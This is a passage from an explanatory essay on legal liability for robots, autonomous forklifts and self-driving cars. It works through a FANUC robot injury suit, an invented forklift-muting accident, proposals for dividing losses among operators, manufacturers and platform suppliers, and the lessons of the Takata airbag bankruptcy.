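On 22 July 2023, Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, was helping an engineer take apart a FANUC robot. According to his complaint, the engineer was trying to remove a motor at the robot's base when the arm swung free with the force of a counterweight of about 8,000 pounds, throwing Hinterdobler to the floor and knocking him unconscious.

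Manufacturing Dive reports that Hinterdobler sued both companies for $51 million in July 2025, including about $1 million in medical costs so far. The complaint alleges that Tesla had moved the robot to an area not meant for such equipment, and that it introduced new safety procedures after the accident. The case moved to federal court in September 2025, and Tesla then asked the court to dismiss the claims against it under California's exclusive remedy rule. The court had not ruled at the time of the article.

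Tesla has a strong argument if Hinterdobler was its employee and no exception applies. FANUC cannot use that argument, but it can reply that Tesla chose where and how to do the repair. If Tesla leaves the case, the remaining dispute will be whether FANUC made the robot safe to take apart and warned technicians about the energy stored in the arm.

### A muted forklift and a missed worker

In this invented case, a warehouse uses building cameras to decide when to mute an autonomous forklift's own safety system. The integrator built the arrangement from free example software like NVIDIA's Outside-In blueprint. Staff stack goods that hide part of the trailer entrance from the only camera covering it. A worker walks in unseen, so the program still counts zero people in the trailer and mutes the safety system. The forklift reverses and crushes the worker's leg.

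**The integrator** is the most exposed to liability. The machine-control standard ISO 13849-1 allows muting only if other measures keep people safe and the muting does not weaken the original protection. The integrator therefore has to show that the cameras protect people in the trailer at least as well as the forklift's own sensors. If workers enter the trailer 20 times a day and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000, the cameras will miss someone about every 500 days. In a warehouse with 50 such trailers, that becomes about every ten days. A second camera or a rule against muting while anything blocks the view might have prevented this accident.

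In Europe, the integrator may also have made a substantial modification. If the forklift's maker provided a mute signal for exactly this use, the maker foresaw the change. If the integrator connected to the safety controls in a way the maker hadn't provided for, the integrator probably has to reassess the forklift as its manufacturer.

In America, the worker would probably sue the integrator first. The integrator could hardly argue that nobody expected a person in the trailer, since its software counts people there. It would be in much the same position as Prodomax with its wall. In *Abdou Boye v. Connor Corp*, a company had allegedly disabled a press's safety systems before selling the press to the injured worker's employer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss that claim before trial.

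**The blueprint's author** has a better defence. It did not choose the camera positions, and under the component parts doctrine it is generally not liable for someone else's design if its own software was sound. The worker would have to show that the example program was itself defective, for instance because it relied on a single camera, or that the author had failed to disclose a known weakness. Advertising could also matter, since the worker would cite NVIDIA's promise of "more reliable safety coverage than inside-out alone can provide", and NVIDIA would cite its release notes, which warn against using some features in production.

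**The employer** should have kept the camera's view clear and trained its staff to do so. It may be fined, and its insurance pays workers' compensation, but in America the worker probably cannot sue the employer. In Germany, too, statutory accident insurance largely replaces claims against the employer.

Suppose the worker's losses are $2 million, of which workers' compensation has already paid $400,000. If the worker wins the full amount from the integrator, many states require the worker to repay the $400,000 to the employer's insurer. The integrator then bears the whole $2 million, and the employer and its insurer bear nothing, even though the employer's staff blocked the camera. Some states reduce the award by the employer's share of the fault, which shifts part of the loss to the worker. The integrator can usually recover money from the employer only if the employer agreed in the contract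 to indemnify it.

Liability changes again if the employer installs the software itself. NVIDIA now offers tools that let an AI agent set up and run the blueprint from a single prompt, so a warehouse may no longer think it needs an integrator. In Europe, such an employer could take on a manufacturer's duties. In America, it would usually keep its protection from lawsuits, and the worker could sue only the forklift's maker and the free software's developer.

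## Who should bear the loss

Liability rules often put a loss on whoever the victim can sue, like the integrator in the forklift accident, and contracts then move it to whoever had less bargaining power. Four proposals, three for self-driving cars and one for AI products in general, would divide the losses differently.

### The operator pays every victim

Changing Lanes proposes that a company that claims its driving system is safe should accept all liability for accidents that happen while the system is driving. The injured person would deal only with that company, which could recover money from its suppliers later. The argument has four steps:

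1. Regulators and the public cannot easily measure how safe a driving system is.
2. They can see whether a company is willing to pay for its accidents, and a company that trusts its system will be.
3. States should therefore give robotaxi permits only to companies that accept liability. A company can take back a public promise in its customer terms, as Mercedes-Benz largely did, but it cannot rewrite a permit.
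4. Insurers can price a liability that a company accepts in advance more easily than the risk of a verdict like the one in *Benavides*.

Texas could add such a condition by regulation, without a new law, according to Changing Lanes.

The second step is the weakest. A company may accept liability because it is rich, or because it has little to lose. A start-up with $3 million in the bank risks the same $3 million whether its car causes $10 million of harm or $100 million. The permit would therefore also have to require enough insurance to pay victims. It would also have to name one company, since the developer and the operator may be separate firms, as in the four test cases.

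### Manufacturers pay through a fund

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) take workers' compensation as their model. They argue that because the people in a highly automated car have no control over it, the manufacturer is best placed to make it safer. They also expect product liability to become unworkable, because when driving software keeps learning and changing, a jury can hardly decide whether a reasonable alternative design existed.

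They propose a national fund that would compensate anyone injured by the operation of a Level 4 or Level 5 car, with few exceptions, whether or not the car was defective. Manufacturers would pay for the fund, at first according to market share and later according to how much the fund paid out for each company's cars. The scheme would start when about a quarter of all registered vehicles were highly automated. A Cato Institute article proposes a similar system for all cars, including those that people drive.

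In return, victims would lose the right to sue for ordinary damages, and the fund would limit what they receive. Suppose the pedestrian's $10 million consists of $2.5 million in medical bills, $1.5 million in lost wages and $6 million for pain and suffering. The fund would pay the medical bills, less small co-payments. It would pay at most $1 million for the wages and $500,000 for permanent injury, so she would get about $4 million. The car's buyer could purchase extra cover that would also protect her, but a robotaxi operator she cannot sue has little reason to buy it.

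Under Abraham and Rabin's plan, platform suppliers would pay nothing into the fund, and victims could sue them only for punitive damages. They expect manufacturers to estimate how often each supplier's parts will cause accidents and recover the cost through indemnities or lower prices for those parts. They reject law professor David Vladeck's proposal to make component makers jointly liable with the manufacturer.

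The fund should also reduce legal costs, though perhaps not by much. Abraham and Rabin cite a study from the 1980s which found that lawyers received 45 cents of every dollar spent on car-accident suits. But another study they cite estimated that a no-fault system for ordinary cars would reduce transaction costs only from 33% to 26%.

### The computer as a driver

Koopman points out in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that when a streetcar driver negligently runs a red light, the victim can claim from the driver's employer. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) want legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver" so that a victim could bring the same kind of claim when software runs a red light.

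*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) proposes making the manufacturer responsible for the computer driver's negligence, because it is the company that needs an incentive to make the system safe. The standard would be a "reasonable driver", not an average one. Product liability would keep its usual role but no longer be the only remedy for everyday crashes. The federal government would still regulate equipment, and the states would still regulate driving.

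The choice of standard matters because companies prefer to be compared with the general driving population. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that this population includes people who are drunk, texting or inexperienced, so a well-engineered system looks very good beside it. In case B, the developer might show that its fleet hits 80% fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. This would not help under Widen and Koopman's test, because a careful human would have stopped for someone on a crossing.

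Some cases would be harder. In January 2026 a Zoox robotaxi struck a car door that opened in front of it, and the company said the contact was unavoidable. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, questions this kind of explanation. A court would have to decide whether a careful driver would have left more room beside the parked cars. In Case A, the developer might compare a sudden computer fault to an unforeseeable heart attack, which generally does not make a human driver negligent. If a court agreed, the pedestrian would need product liability after all.

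Greenberg Traurig reported in May 2026 that legislatures had not yet adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard for liability.

### Whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply

Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts should look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The premise is that liability exists mainly to make companies take precautions that are worth their cost. Liability also makes them produce information about risks, which regulators need when a technology is new. That party may be a supplier, and Sharkey quotes the California Supreme Court's view that component makers may be best placed to ensure safety.

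A Florida court reasoned similarly. A pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft because its app required the driver to look away from the road to answer messages. According to Sharkey, the court treated the app as a product largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk.

Under the rule, the supplier should clearly bear the loss in case D. Suppose 20 developers use the platform and the supplier can test the update properly for $200,000. If each developer had to run its own test for $100,000, together they would spend $2 million to find the same error.

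This rule is harder to apply in case C. The developer could have measured the temperature in the compartment in an afternoon, while the supplier would have had to inspect every customer's car. But the supplier could have programmed the computer to stop the car before it overheated, and that one change would have protected every customer. A court would have to compare the costs of these precautions after the accident, when each company has a reason to exaggerate its own.

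### What the developer and the supplier know

The first two proposals leave the developer to recover the supplier's share of the cost, so they work best if the developer understands the risk it is taking on. The developer knows far more than the supplier about how the machine will be used, including the roads, the temperatures and its own driving software. The supplier knows more about the platform and may receive fault reports from every customer. If three developers each see one unexplained computer fault in a year, each may dismiss it as chance, but a supplier that receives all three reports can look for a common cause.

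Abraham and Rabin's plan also requires the developer to estimate how often the supplier's parts will fail. That is realistic for brake hoses, which have a long record. Miller Canfield notes that parts for automated driving are new, come in small batches and may not have been fully tested, so the developer's estimate may be little more than a guess.

Having the developer pay victims first is still reasonable, because the developer chose the parts and victims can easily find it. But the developer's knowledge of the roads is a poor reason to make it bear the final cost of a hidden fault in the platform.

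### Whether small developers can get insurance

Self-driving cars could reduce accidents and still increase manufacturers' legal bills. *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) cites a federal study of 5,471 crashes, in which drivers were the primary cause of 5,096 and vehicle problems of only 130. If automation prevented 90% of these crashes, about 547 would remain. With no human driver to blame, manufacturers might be liable for most of them, up to four times the 130 caused by vehicle problems. Marchant and Lindor therefore warn that liability could deter companies from developing vehicles that would save lives. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) also concludes that manufacturers are right to worry.

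Changing Lanes also addresses a more specific concern from the 2012 article, that small operators may be unable to buy insurance. It replies that people said the same in 1993 about systems such as adaptive cruise control, which then spread for 25 years without special protection from lawsuits. This comparison is weak, because a car with cruise control still has a driver who can be blamed and whose insurer can pay.

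A newcomer will find it hard to prove that its cars are safe. Suppose it runs 100 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, and they cause a $10 million accident once every 100 million miles on average. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, or $5,000 per car, which a taxi business might well afford. But to show with 95% confidence that its accident rate is no higher than this, the fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without such an accident, which would take 60 years. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. An insurer will probably charge the newcomer more per car than it charges Waymo, even if their systems are equally safe.

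Changing Lanes replies more convincingly that small companies can face huge verdicts under the present rules too, so rejecting the operator-pays rule would not make them insurable. Abraham and Rabin's fund would help small companies more, because it would at first charge by market share. A careless newcomer would pay no more per car than a careful one until the fund had enough data to tell them apart.

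### Recourse against a much larger supplier

A developer that has paid a victim may find it hard to recover the money from a supplier many times its size. Suppose experts would charge $1 million to prove that the guardrail was at fault, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $200,000. The developer would lose $800,000 even if it won, so the supplier can safely refuse to pay. The developer may also depend on the supplier for updates and its next computer, which is another reason not to sue.

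The supplier may also control the evidence. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, gave US senators an example from *Benavides*. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash. After an independent expert recovered the data from a part of the car, Tesla acknowledged that its servers also held a copy. A developer could be in the same position as the crash victims if only the supplier can read the platform's logs.

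Developers can reduce this problem by requiring logs they can read themselves and negotiating the right to get the supplier's test records after an accident. A law can also give the claim to a stronger party, as Britain does with the vehicle's insurer.

### Shielding suppliers or exposing them

A supplier may pay very little for a dangerous mistake if victims cannot sue it and its contracts limit what customers can recover. Abraham and Rabin expect manufacturers to supervise their suppliers carefully, but a small robot maker cannot supervise NVIDIA. A supplier would still care about its reputation, but that concern encourages safety most when the public learns which part failed. A fund that compensates victims without investigating defects would make that less likely.

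There is good evidence that liability can drive suppliers out of a market. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent medical implants after patients sued it over jaw implants that contained small amounts of its Teflon. Other suppliers also withdrew. In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects most suppliers of implant materials and parts from such suits.

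DuPont earned very little from each implant, so the sales were not worth the legal costs. But a platform supplier sells an expensive product and can include the cost of insurance in the price. Liability is more likely to deter companies that sell cheap sensors or give away safety software. Liability could also lead a platform supplier to offer less help with integration, since that help can create liability in America.

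### One defect in many fleets

A defect in a shared platform can cause many accidents at once. Suppose instead that 20 developers each have their own platform, with a 1% chance per year of a defect that costs $50 million. Their expected losses total $10 million a year. If the defects are independent, an insurer with $100 million available can cover two a year, and three or more will occur in only about one year in a thousand.

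If all 20 developers use the same platform, again with a 1% chance of a defect, the expected loss is still $10 million a year. But it comes as a single $1 billion loss about once a century, which leaves the insurer $900 million short. If the supplier indemnifies each developer for up to $2 million, the developers recover a total of $40 million.

A shared platform may still be the better choice. One supplier can afford more testing than 20 small developers, and it can correct a mistake for all of them. The safety gain could easily outweigh the insurance problem, as long as someone has arranged in advance to pay for the rare large loss.

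### What happened with Takata

The Japanese supplier Takata had about a fifth of the airbag market in 2014. The recalls of its defective inflators eventually covered more than 120 million airbags in over 55 million vehicles (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Takata*, 2018). Nineteen carmakers had used the inflators (Fortune, 2017), and at least 22 deaths had been reported by February 2018 (Carrier Management, 2018).

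Takata had also given carmakers false data about the inflators. It pleaded guilty to fraud in February 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion, made up of $850 million for carmakers, $125 million for injured people and a $25 million fine. In June it filed for bankruptcy with projected liabilities of $10 billion to $50 billion. The sale of nearly all its business raised about $1.6 billion, or 16 cents per dollar of the lowest projection.

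The carmakers' contracts entitled them to recover their recall costs from Takata, but they got back very little. Toyota had set aside $5.1 billion for the recalls and Honda $5 billion, according to Gardner Business Media's *Carmakers Expect to Pay Most Takata Recall Costs*. Toyota received $141 million from the $850 million fund and Honda received $122 million, according to Gardner Business Media's *Takata Will Pay U.S. Carmakers $182 Million for Airbag Inflator Recalls*. That is less than 3% of what each had set aside. They may have recovered a little more in the bankruptcy itself, but both had warned that most of their claims might go unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Honda, Carmakers Say They May End Up With Most Takata Costs* (2017).

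The carmakers had to help keep Takata in business because they needed its replacement parts. When its American companies filed for bankruptcy, carmakers owed them about $285 million. They could have kept this money to cover part of their own claims, but agreed to pay it in return for priority over other creditors.

Injured people also depended on the carmakers. Thirteen carmakers contributed between $80 million and $130 million to compensate them, according to Business Insurance's *Automakers to provide up to $130M for Takatas US settlement*. The money was still likely to fall short of full compensation, but victims kept the right to sue the carmakers. Honda promised to fully compensate people injured in its cars.

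Takata's bankruptcy supports making the company behind the finished product pay first, because the supplier that caused the harm could not pay. It also shows a weakness in Abraham and Rabin's scheme, which would rely on indemnities. They cite Takata as a possible reason to keep punitive damages against suppliers, but a bankrupt supplier cannot pay those either. Sharkey's approach would correctly identify Takata as the company that could have prevented the deaths at the lowest cost, but would not by itself have provided the money to pay for the harm.

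NVIDIA is far richer than Takata was, but its wealth does not help a customer whose contract sets a low cap on NVIDIA's liability. Takata's inflators became dangerous over years, whereas a bad software update from a platform supplier could affect every customer's fleet overnight. The supplier could withdraw the update just as quickly, but a faulty chip would need a physical recall. Developers can limit the damage by installing each update on a few cars first.

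### Disagreements about facts and about fairness

Evidence could narrow some of these disputes, because they are about facts. Insurers' records could show what premiums newcomers pay and whether those premiums fall as they gain experience. Figures on recourse claims would show how much developers recover from large suppliers, although companies usually settle such claims in private. Researchers could also compare how suppliers behave in countries that expose them to liability and in countries that protect them from it.

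Other disputes, such as whether to limit payments for lost wages, would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, including accident rates. Abraham and Rabin limit these payments partly because every buyer pays for the fund through the price of the car. Without a limit, people with low incomes would help pay for the much larger wage losses of people with high incomes. A surgeon who can never operate again might reply that this does not justify leaving her with most of her loss.

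Suppose a robotaxi slides on ice that neither a careful driver nor any existing sensor could have detected, and it injures a man on the pavement. The car has no defect, and no company could have prevented the accident at a reasonable cost. Abraham and Rabin's fund would pay him, and so would the operator if it had accepted all liability for its car's accidents. Under Widen and Koopman's test he would probably get nothing, and under Sharkey's approach a court would have no obvious company to hold liable. Whether he should be paid depends on whether people who profit from a new technology owe something to those it injures through bad luck.
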